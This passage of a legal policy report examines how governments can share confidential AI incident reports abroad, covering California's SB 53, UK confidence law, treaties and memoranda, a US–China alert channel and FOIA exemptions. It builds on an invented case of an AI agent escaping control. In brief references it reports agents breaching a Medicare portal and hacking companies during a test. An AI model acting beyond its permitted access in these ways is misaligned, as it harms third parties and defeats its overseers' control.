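The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government, depends on agreements with developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulatory agency, so the AI Office would have the same doubt about CAISI as about AISI. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and said it planned to work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on safety. The companies evidently knew that the two governments would work together, but the announcement did not set out the agreements' terms, so it is weak evidence that either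 company consented to sending an incident file abroad.

### The American state laws

Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", according to the text on Counsel Stack. The list does not include foreign governments. When officials transmit a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

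The law does not expressly forbid sending reports to anyone else, but courts often infer that a legislature that lists permitted recipients meant to exclude others. The instruction to consider national security also makes it less likely that the law implicitly permits sending reports to foreign governments. A California official who wanted to help the AI Office would be safer sending the report to a federal agency and letting it decide whether to share it. That agency would need its own authority under the Trade Secrets Act to do so.

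California could not easily solve this through an agreement with the EU either, because the U.S. Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. States sign many non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, but such a memorandum would do little to overcome a limit in California's own statute.

Foreign governments can at least read what California publishes. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires that report to be anonymous and aggregated, so it may reveal a trend but will not help anyone fix a particular flaw.

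A foreign authority would need to check New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 separately before relying on either. According to Fischer and Presta, both laws use California's definition of an incident but shorten the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. They may also differ from California's law on who can receive a report. If either law restricts recipients as California's does, a report filed within 72 hours could still take much longer to reach a foreign authority.

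### The United Kingdom

No British statute specifies when AISI may send incident reports abroad. That depends on its agreements with developers, and on the common law where those agreements don't cover the question.

English courts enforce a duty of confidence against anyone, including a public body, who receives information in circumstances that make its confidentiality clear. In *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a senior tax official had acted unlawfully by discussing a taxpayer's affairs with journalists. The court reasoned that an authority that receives confidential information for one public purpose generally may not use it for another. Whether AISI may send a developer's report to Canada therefore depends largely on why the developer supplied it. A transfer is harder to justify if their agreement gives the purpose as "evaluating the model" than if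 it mentions international work on AI safety.

In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed an AI security partnership between their two institutes, with more emphasis on sharing information about frontier AI risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A partnership between governments does not release AISI from its promises to a company, but it may influence how a court interprets later agreements, since a developer that signs one now should expect AISI to talk to its Canadian counterpart.

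The common law also allows disclosure without consent when the public interest in it is strong enough. If an unfixed flaw threatened Canadian hospitals, AISI would have a good case for telling Canada about it. This makes British law more flexible than Article 78, because officials need no formal arrangement and the recipient need not be a regulator. It is also less certain, because officials may learn whether a disclosure was lawful only after a developer sues.

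AISI has more freedom to share facts that it discovers itself. Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily claim that what strangers on the open internet saw during AISI's own incident in July was a trade secret. AISI may have less freedom to share the logs of how the models behaved internally, because they may contain information that the companies supplied under their agreements.

### Asking the developer

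The simplest way for an authority to send a report abroad is with the developer's permission. A company that owns a secret can generally let others disclose it, and an authority with written consent has much less reason to worry about what counts as "adequate" or "authorized by law".

The developer's consent doesn't remove every obstacle. Under Article 78, the developer can waive protection for its own business information, but not the protection for investigations or national security. It also cannot consent on behalf of others whose information is in the file. In the invented case, the logs may contain the hosting company's secrets and its customers' personal data. The maker of the file-transfer program may also object to the Office sending details of an unfixed flaw to three more governments.

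A developer willing to share can avoid some of these problems by filing the report with each government itself. The AI Office then needs no gateway, because it isn't sending the report abroad. Direct filing can also protect the report better, as it does under the American statute on cyber incident reports. The developer has to do more work, and the authorities may receive slightly different accounts, but the developer at least knows who has its report.

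A developer can refuse consent, and is most likely to do so when the incident is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit in the receiving country. Companies have been slow to tell even those most affected. When one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

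If another government had learned of the Medicare breach during that month but needed OpenAI's permission to share the information, Australia might have waited just as long. OpenAI might have agreed, but a company that is still investigating has a good reason to ask for more time.

Asking the developer for permission can also leave an authority worse off. Once the developer has objected in writing, officials can no longer argue that they thought it would not mind, and an institute that overrides the objection may lose access to the company's next model. The AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill, but it still needs an arrangement under paragraph 5 to send confidential information abroad against a company's wishes.

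Authorities can reduce the problem by asking developers for consent before an incident. An agreement on model testing, or the form for reporting incidents, could name the foreign bodies that may receive a report and give the developer a few days to object to particular passages. A developer would probably agree more readily to share the timeline and exploit details than its training methods. A foreign government also needs the timeline and exploit details first, since officials in Canberra, for example, can protect a hosting company from the same attack without knowing how the developer trained its model.

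## What information-sharing agreements oblige governments to do

A developer's consent allows an authority to send an incident report abroad, but only an agreement between the two governments can place a duty on the one that receives it. Since 2024, governments have announced several agreements and declarations about sharing information on AI, but none of the published texts obliges a government to send an incident report to another or to keep one secret. Governments could still negotiate an agreement that does, and its value would depend on its legal form and a few practical clauses.

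### The legal force of an agreement

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, and its title matters little. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting were binding, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. When British drafters want to avoid this result, they write a memorandum of understanding, which records what governments intend to do without binding them in law. They use "will" and "participants" in it instead of the "shall" and "parties" they use in treaties.

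A government can breach a treaty promise of secrecy even when its courts act lawfully under domestic law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, but a judge deciding whether to release a file may have to apply that law anyway. In the UK and Australia, a treaty generally does not change the law that courts apply until Parliament passes a statute. In the United States, some treaties take effect as federal law immediately and others need a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce an international judgment that the country had promised by treaty to obey.

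The EU must also settle who may sign an agreement. In *France v Commission* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's attempt to conclude, by itself, a competition enforcement agreement with the United States that included exchanging information. The AI Act lets the Commission conclude confidentiality arrangements, but a full treaty might still need approval from the member states' governments in the Council.

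American presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty. These executive agreements also bind the United States under international law, and they can sometimes override state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that California could not enforce a law requiring insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies because it conflicted with the foreign policy behind several executive agreements. An agreement on AI incidents might therefore override California's records law, but it would probably not override a federal statute such as the Freedom of Information Act unless Congress had authorised the agreement. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement on Canadian potatoes because it bypassed a procedure set by Congress.

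A memorandum of understanding normally does not change domestic law. Agencies find it attractive because they can often sign one quickly, without asking their legislatures. Officials usually comply because they want to keep receiving reports. A memorandum can also help indirectly in court, since an English judge deciding whether AISI received a file in confidence could consider the memorandum under which it was shared.

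Political declarations are weaker still. Leaders use them to announce aims, usually without specifying which official must do what, or by when.

The developer can rarely sue under these instruments. American courts presume that treaties do not create rights for private parties, and British courts do not enforce treaties that Parliament has not enacted. Many investment treaties give companies a right to arbitration, but no AI agreement announced so far does. A company can ask its own government to complain to the other government. That would not help the developer in the invented case if the American agency released the file, because the agency belongs to the developer's own government. The developer would need a remedy in American law.

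### From joint testing to incidents

Early AI agreements mainly covered model testing. In April 2024 the United States and the UK signed a memorandum on cooperation between their AI institutes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries planned to explore staff exchanges, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The announcement mentions neither incidents nor confidentiality, although the memorandum may cover them.

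In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) says that members "plan" to share research and that their work "may include" sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". A member could share nothing without breaching the statement, which does not mention incidents. The members' first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's fact sheet on the launch (2024). Anyone could already download that model, so the test gave members little practice in protecting a company's secrets.

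Leaders began to address AI incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement led by Finland and Norway in September, asks governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". This could mean reporting to one another in confidence or reporting to the public, a difference that matters greatly to developers.

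In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), nine governments and nine companies recognise the value of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" and signs that serious harm may follow. They want this information shared among companies, among governments, and between the two groups. They also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which suggests that they have not agreed they need one.

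The declaration promises confidentiality only to whistleblowers, who are to have secure channels for raising concerns. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their model evaluations. They do not define "non-sensitive", so a government could publish findings that the developer considers sensitive without clearly breaking its commitment.

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. This could matter in an English court, because a company that has publicly supported governments sharing incident information would find it harder to claim surprise when AISI shared some. But signing does not amount to consent to send a particular file to a particular country.

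### Sensitive channels

The UK and Canada have gone a little further in their renewed partnership, under which they intend to improve information-sharing "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office. The Five Eyes are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence services have worked together for decades. Information sent through their channels is normally classified and subject to originator control, so a report shared this way would probably reach few people.

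That protection would also prevent an engineer without a security clearance from reading the report, along with the hosting company that needs to defend itself. A secure channel keeps outsiders from reading a report on its way to Ottawa, but AISI still needs the right to send it.

The EU is outside the Five Eyes, but it has binding agreements with the United States, Australia and the UK on protecting classified information. Such agreements generally impose originator control, which means the recipient needs the originator's consent to share the information further. The AI Office could use them only for material that qualified for EU classification, which depends on whether unauthorised disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or its member states. Details of an unfixed flaw in widely used software might qualify, but a company's training methods probably would not, however valuable they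 are to the company.

### Singapore's proposed trial

At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for international AI incident reporting. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong wanted to test this and learn the practical difficulties before anyone considers a wider framework.

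Exchanging information securely is different from keeping it confidential. Encryption can protect a report from hackers on its way to Australia, but an Australian official could still have to release it to a journalist.

Wong also wants to learn from near misses noticed by users of AI, including businesses and governments, even where no law requires a report. More kinds of people would then have an interest in what stays confidential. A hospital that reports a chatbot's dangerous advice may care most about patients' privacy, while the developer may want to keep the model's weaknesses confidential. The hospital may have no power to waive the developer's confidentiality.

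A pilot could begin with information that would do little damage if it leaked, such as brief timelines. Countries could send exploit details only after they had seen how each participant handled a records request. But a successful trial with harmless reports would be weak evidence of how participants would respond when a newspaper or a court sought a damaging one.

The four governments that hold the invented file take part in these initiatives in different combinations:

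| Instrument | Which of the file's four holders take part | What it provides on incidents | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | United States, UK | Nothing in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| International network's mission statement, November 2024 | EU, United States, UK, Australia | Nothing | Public |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | EU, Australia | A call for shared reporting | Public |
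| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | UK | Channels for "sensitive reporting", which may include incidents | Not in the announcement |
| Singapore's pilot, October 2026 | Open to interested countries | Common categories and secure exchange | A proposal, with no agreement yet |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | UK | Support for sharing and for exploring a mechanism | Public |

Only the network includes the AI Office, the American agency, the Australian department and AISI, and its founding statement does not mention incidents. The AI Act's gateway requires a confidentiality arrangement, but the AI Office could not use any of the public texts to show that it has one with any of the other three.

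Governments may have agreed to confidentiality terms in documents that they did not attach to their announcements. Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to publish many executive agreements and the more significant non-binding instruments, with exceptions that include classified ones. An unpublished promise might influence officials, but it is much less useful to a developer, which cannot check the terms before deciding how much to report.

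### A warning line between the United States and China

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). Days later, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

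The two governments have made a political commitment, but few details are public. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written just before the White House announcement, reported that the leaders had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. In November Bessent still described the channel as something the countries would create (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. A Reuters account of that meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent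 says*, 2026) does not mention the channel, and it is unclear whether the channel is working yet.

When the AI Office sends a file to Australia, it worries mostly that Australian law will make the file public. If an American agency sent the same file to China, the main danger would be that Chinese officials could use the exploit details to attack American companies, even while keeping them secret. A use limitation would forbid this, but the United States would have great difficulty checking compliance. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, although experts they cite see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

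An alert could give only the time of the incident, the kind of system affected and a contact. Its main purpose would be to prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

Telling another government that an AI agent caused a cyberattack by accident helps only if that government believes it. A state that had launched the attack deliberately could say the same, so a recipient such as Beijing might ask for logs showing that the agent had acted without orders. Those logs could contain the exploit. The two governments might avoid sharing the exploit by agreeing in advance on evidence that reveals less, such as a record of when the developer cut the agent off, but a suspicious recipient may not accept it.

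Sending an alert could also make it harder for a government to keep the same information secret at home. If an American agency had already shared a fact with the Chinese government, it would struggle to persuade a judge that the fact was too sensitive to release to an American journalist. This is another reason to keep alerts separate from the full report.

Abuse of an alert is also awkward to penalize. An ally that mishandles a file may stop receiving files for a while, but if the United States stopped warning China after a leak, it would increase the risk of the misunderstanding that the channel exists to prevent.

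Even a well-protected channel needs people who know how to respond to a warning. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, argues that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue.

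### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of the proposal's four "guardrails" is that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement of 30 November contains nothing about how governments would protect the reports they share. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and these may cover some of those protections.

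The British government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order may work well for most of the agreement, but it is awkward for confidentiality, because a British promise to protect foreign reports could conflict with existing records law until Parliament changed it. The government could either promise only what current law allows or commit to legislating later.

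Governments look unlikely to agree on a binding compact soon. President Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Two agencies that want to share incident reports next year would probably do better to write their own memorandum than to wait for a compact.

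### The clauses a working arrangement needs

If the AI Office and the Australian department decided to write an information-sharing agreement before the next incident, they would need to settle at least seven matters.

The developer in the invented case marked every page of its report confidential, so an official in Canberra would learn very little from the marks. A better marking clause would require the sender to mark individual passages, give the reason for each mark and set a date to review it. The mark on the exploit details might expire 90 days after users can install a fix, while the training methods could stay marked for years. Good marks help an official find the right exemption quickly, and they are evidence that the information arrived in confidence. But they cannot create an exemption, just as the Census Bureau's printed "Confidential" did not protect the paper company in *St.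 Regis*.

A clause on permitted use would list what the department may do with the file, such as warning hospitals and checking government systems. If the developer fears foreign penalties, the clause should also bar the department from using the file for enforcement. It should still let investigators act on evidence they obtain elsewhere, because otherwise a company could shield itself from punishment by reporting everything it knew. Domestic law limits any promise not to enforce. An Australian or British authority generally cannot give up by agreement a power that Parliament gave it to protect the public, and the department could not normally promise what prosecutors would do.

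Onward transfer depends heavily on how the agreement defines the recipient. AISI is part of a government department, so an agreement that names the department might let many more officials read a report than one that names AISI. The agreement could require the AI Office's written consent for transfers beyond the named recipient and make each new holder accept the same terms. It should probably allow an exception for emergencies, with notice to the Office afterwards, because the Office may be unreachable at night. The recipient would still have to obey court orders, and police, auditors and parliamentary committees may have legal powers to demand the report without the Office's consent.

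A duty to give notice of any demand may be the most useful clause for the effort it requires. The department could promise to tell the Office within two working days when someone requested the file or sought a court order for it. The Office could then send its objections, and the developer could hire an Australian lawyer. Even if the objections failed, the maker of the file-transfer program might have time to finish its fix. The agreement should say who tells the developer, because the department and the Office might each assume the other had done so. Some court orders and criminal investigations forbid the recipient to tell anyone, and a records law may set a deadline that leaves the developer only a few days.

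The department could also agree to resist disclosure by claiming every exemption that properly applies, asking a court to keep the file sealed and appealing against an order to release it. This promise would matter most where an exemption allows officials to withhold the document but does not require them to. The department could not promise to win, or to claim an exemption it knew did not apply. An American agency would have to be even more careful about what it promised, because the Department of Justice conducts most federal litigation and might decide not to appeal.

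The two sides need to distinguish a leak from a disclosure required by law. If every release under a court order counted as a breach, a careful recipient could never sign. The department could promise to tell the Office about any leak at once, try to contain the damage and investigate. The Office could respond by suspending further sharing. Compensation is unlikely under a non-binding memorandum, and suspension can hurt the Office too if it needs reports in return.

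The developer gains little from these obligations unless it can enforce them itself. The department could give the developer a separate undertaking, enforceable under Australian law, to follow the notice and security terms. The department's lawyers might well refuse, since this would expose it to a claim for damages. They might accept a narrower promise to consult the developer before releasing anything.

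A clause requiring governments to return or delete shared information would eventually reduce the number of copies, and it would help the Office carry over the AI Act's rule that authorities delete data they no longer need. But archive laws can restrict governments from destroying or giving away their own records. American agencies may do so only under rules approved by the National Archives, and Australia's Archives Act also restricts destruction. Once someone has requested a file or started a lawsuit over it, deleting it could be a crime. The clause should therefore require deletion as soon as domestic law permits, and restrict access until then.

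For the most dangerous pages, the Office could let Australian officials read the exploit details on its own computers, with downloads switched off, instead of handing over a copy. The department might then hold no record of those details except its officials' notes. This would be slow in an emergency, and engineers in Canberra could not run the exploit against their own systems to see whether it worked.

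## Public-records requests in the United States

The American agency's copy of the hypothetical file falls under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone, including a foreign journalist or one of the developer's rivals, request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Suppose the agency is CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and a reporter requests every record on the agent's escape.

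### From the request to a judge

CAISI would first search its files and email. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives, so it would not matter that the file came from Brussels. The AI Office could try to keep control by attaching terms to the file. A Senate committee succeeded this way in *ACLU v. CIA* (2016). An appeals court held that the committee's report on CIA interrogations was not a CIA record, largely because the committee had told the agency in a letter that it would keep control of its work. But Congress is not subject to FOIA, and the judges gave weight to its constitutional role. A foreign regulator would have a harder time, especially once CAISI's engineers had used the file.

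The Freedom of Information Act gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request, plus ten in unusual circumstances, but many agencies take far longer. The public filed a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026), a White House office, reported receiving only 13 requests in one recent quarter but had a backlog of 144. These delays give exploit details some protection but do little to protect training methods.

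Before releasing business information, an agency must usually notify whoever submitted it and consider any objection. If the agency rejects a company's objection, the company can seek the court review that *Chrysler* allows, known as a reverse-FOIA case. In the invented case, CAISI got the file from the AI Office, so it might notify only the Office. Some agencies' rules also protect companies that supply information indirectly, but the developer would be safer if the Office put the developer's name and contact address on the file.

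If CAISI refuses the request or misses the deadline, the reporter can sue. The agency must then justify each refusal, normally in a "Vaughn index", which describes every withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The judge decides the matter afresh and can read the documents in private.

Two general rules limit what an agency can withhold. It must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it may also withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected generic statements that disclosure would discourage frank discussion. The court said the government had to explain how releasing the particular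 documents would do harm.

### Classifying the file

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. The current order is Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, which the D.C. Circuit (2025) applied. It allows officials to classify information that a foreign government, or an international organisation of governments, supplies with the expectation that the United States will keep it in confidence. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information would damage national security.

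President Clinton's 1995 order dropped that presumption, and President Bush restored it in 2003. Rulings from the years between are a weaker guide today because the government then had to show the harm without the presumption.

The AI Office sent the file in confidence, so on a literal reading of the order, CAISI could ask for all four parts to be classified. A requester would reply that an American company's account of its own accident doesn't become foreign government information just because it passed through the AI Office. That objection has some force for the timeline but much less for the exploit details, since the order separately allows classification of weaknesses in systems that matter to national security.

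The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. They can still classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

Classification makes it harder to fix the flaw, because the people who maintain the file-transfer program probably have no security clearance. Even CAISI's researchers might have to study the exploit on a network separate from the machines they use for testing. The order lets an agency head show classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

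CAISI could write an unclassified summary for the engineers. The summary would also be an agency record, so the reporter could request it and CAISI would need another exemption to withhold it. A better compromise is to classify only the steps that reproduce the attack, and to publish the warning and the fix.

### What Congress would have to write

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. It is the most dependable protection a shared report could have. According to the *Exemption 3* chapter of the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, the agency does not have to show foreseeable harm, and courts generally consider only whether the statute qualifies and whether it covers the records.

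A statute qualifies under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) only if it leaves the agency no discretion to release the information, sets criteria for withholding it, or names the types of material to withhold. A statute enacted after 28 October 2009 must also cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3. Courts enforce this requirement literally. In 2015 a federal court refused to let an agency rely on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 because Congress had left out the citation. A new AI law that required agencies to "keep foreign incident reports confidential" without including the citation would also fail to qualify.

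Congress has passed statutes that exempt some foreign regulators' material from disclosure, including in securities, but no federal statute appears to cover AI incident reports from abroad. The D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) that the Trade Secrets Act does not provide such an exemption because it gives officials no criteria for deciding what to withhold.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closer. It requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators", which include technical details of a security weakness, when someone outside the federal government shares them under the Act. The exploit details fit that description, but the Act does not cover sharing by foreign powers. The details could therefore be protected if the developer sent them directly to a US federal agency, but probably not if the AI Office sent them.

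The Act is also in force only until 11 December 2026, under a stopgap measure, and industry groups want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Information that companies share before the Act expires should stay protected, because the Act's rules continue to apply to it. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in 2003, when it described as "formalistic logic" the argument that export-licensing records had lost protection because a statute had lapsed.

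Another statute, section 130c of Title 10, lets a few departments withhold sensitive information that comes from a foreign government or international organisation. Under the U.S. Code's *Nondisclosure of information*, the foreign body must itself be keeping the information from the public. It must also have asked in writing for secrecy or supplied the information on that condition, unless the information belongs to a category listed in the American department's regulations. The AI Office could easily meet these terms. But according to a summary in *Title 10, §130c*, the statute covers only the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy and, for the Coast Guard, the Secretary of Homeland Security, so it does not extend to CAISI, which belongs to the Department of Commerce.

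The Office could get around this by sending the file to the Department of Energy, which could forward it to CAISI. If the Secretary of Energy determines that foreign information is sensitive and passes it to another agency with notice of that decision, that agency must withhold it too. However, the EU's gateway might not allow the transfer, because the department isn't obviously an AI regulator.

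A treaty might also qualify as an Exemption 3 statute. The Department of Justice's guide reports that two courts have treated treaties on cooperation in criminal cases, one with Switzerland and one with South Korea, as such statutes. Both treaties took effect in American law without further legislation, and both contained a confidentiality clause. They predate 2009, so it is unclear whether a new AI treaty would have to cite the FOIA paragraph, but a careful drafter would include the citation anyway. A memorandum of understanding between two agencies would not qualify, even if it cited that paragraph.

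### Is the incident commercial information?

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained "from a person". Most courts also required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, until the Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

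The justices left open whether the assurance is necessary. Multiple courts have since held that it is not, according to Wolff, McCarthy and Sterling (2021). The developer in the invented case got an assurance from the AI Office but not from any American official. CAISI could remove the doubt by confirming in writing, when it receives the file, that it will treat the commercial parts as confidential.

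A foreign government counts as a "person". In *Stone v. Export-Import Bank of the United States* (1977), a federal appeals court held that the Soviet Union's Bank for Foreign Trade was a person even though it was an agency of the Soviet state. *Comstock Intern. v. Export-Import Bank of US* reached the same result from the statutory definition, which includes any "public or private organization". The definition excludes federal agencies, but the AI Office is not a federal agency.

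However, the agency must have *obtained* the information. After Bloomberg requested records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, the Second Circuit held in 2010 that details such as each loan's amount and date did not come "from" the borrowing banks. By that reasoning, if CAISI reproduced the attack in its own laboratory, Exemption 4 would cover the results only where they repeated the developer's secrets.

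The hardest question is whether information about an incident is commercial at all. The developer's training methods and monitoring clearly are. The best precedent for withholding the timeline is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), in which the D.C. Circuit let the nuclear regulator withhold safety reports that an industry body had voluntarily given it on condition that it not release them. Those reports covered events at power plants, much as AI incident reports cover events at developers. But in 2023 the same court held, in a case about companies that supplied drugs for federal executions, that information does not become commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. That ruling gives the reporter a good argument that the timeline of an agent's escape is factual information about an accident rather than commercial information.

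The foreseeable-harm rule has also restored part of the harm test that *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that an agency relying on Exemption 4 must show likely harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. CAISI could easily show such harm for commercial secrets such as a training method, which a rival could copy. It would have a weaker case if the only harm were embarrassment over an eleven-hour delay. The government may answer that it need not show harm because the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the disclosure, but that argument only works for information the Act covers.

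Castellano (2022), in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act*, advises companies to consider whether confidential information they give the government might become public. The developer should do this before it writes the report. If it puts the timeline and the training methods in separate documents, an official can withhold one and release the other without heavy redactions.

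### The AI Office's opinion

Exemption 5 covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that a court would not order the agency to give its opponent in a lawsuit. It protects the advice that officials give one another before a decision, and the advice of their lawyers. A document giving the AI Office's view of whether a fine would survive a challenge is the kind that an American agency would withhold if its own staff had written it.

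But the Office is not a federal agency. Courts sometimes treat an outside adviser's work as internal, because an agency needs candid advice from its consultants as much as from its own staff. The Supreme Court limited this exception in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). Native American tribes had written to the Interior Department about how to divide scarce water. The Court held unanimously that the letters were not internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests at the expense of others who wanted the same water.

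In *Lucaj v. FBI* (6th Cir. 2017), the appeals court ruled that the exemption did not cover requests for assistance that the Department of Justice had sent to foreign governments. The FBI had withheld the requests, arguing that the governments on both sides had a common interest in the investigation. The court held that a common interest was not enough, because a foreign government is not an "agency" under FOIA and these governments had not acted as consultants.

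*Lucaj* binds federal courts in only four states, and people requesting CAISI's records could sue in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit has read the consultant exception more broadly. The government might argue there that the Office was giving expert advice on a technical failure, and the argument might succeed if the Office had done nothing else. In the invented case, though, the Office is considering a fine and its analysis supports its own enforcement work, so it looks much more like a party with its own interests than a hired expert.

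CAISI's internal notes about the analysis are safer from disclosure. If a staff member wrote a memo on whether the Office was right and what CAISI should do next, Exemption 5 would normally cover the opinions in it, but usually not the facts. CAISI could not protect the Office's document by attaching it to the memo.

### Law-enforcement files and security flaws

Exemption 7 applies to records that an agency compiled for law-enforcement purposes. Part (D) protects confidential sources, expressly including a "foreign agency or authority". In a criminal investigation or a lawful national security intelligence investigation, it protects everything the source supplied as well as the source's identity. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(D)* adds that courts do not weigh this protection against the public interest.

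A source is confidential if an agency expressly promised it confidentiality or if the circumstances imply such a promise. In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to presume that every source in an FBI investigation expects confidentiality, so an agency should make its promise in writing.

CAISI would struggle to use this exemption because it doesn't enforce any laws. The FBI would have a much better claim if it received the file while investigating the attack on the hosting company. However, the Office could not easily send the file to the FBI through the EU gateway, since the FBI isn't a regulator, and a developer that feared prosecution would be unlikely to welcome the transfer. CAISI could pass the file to investigators instead. In *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a record can qualify even if an agency first gathered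 it for another purpose, but the Office would still have to qualify as a confidential source.

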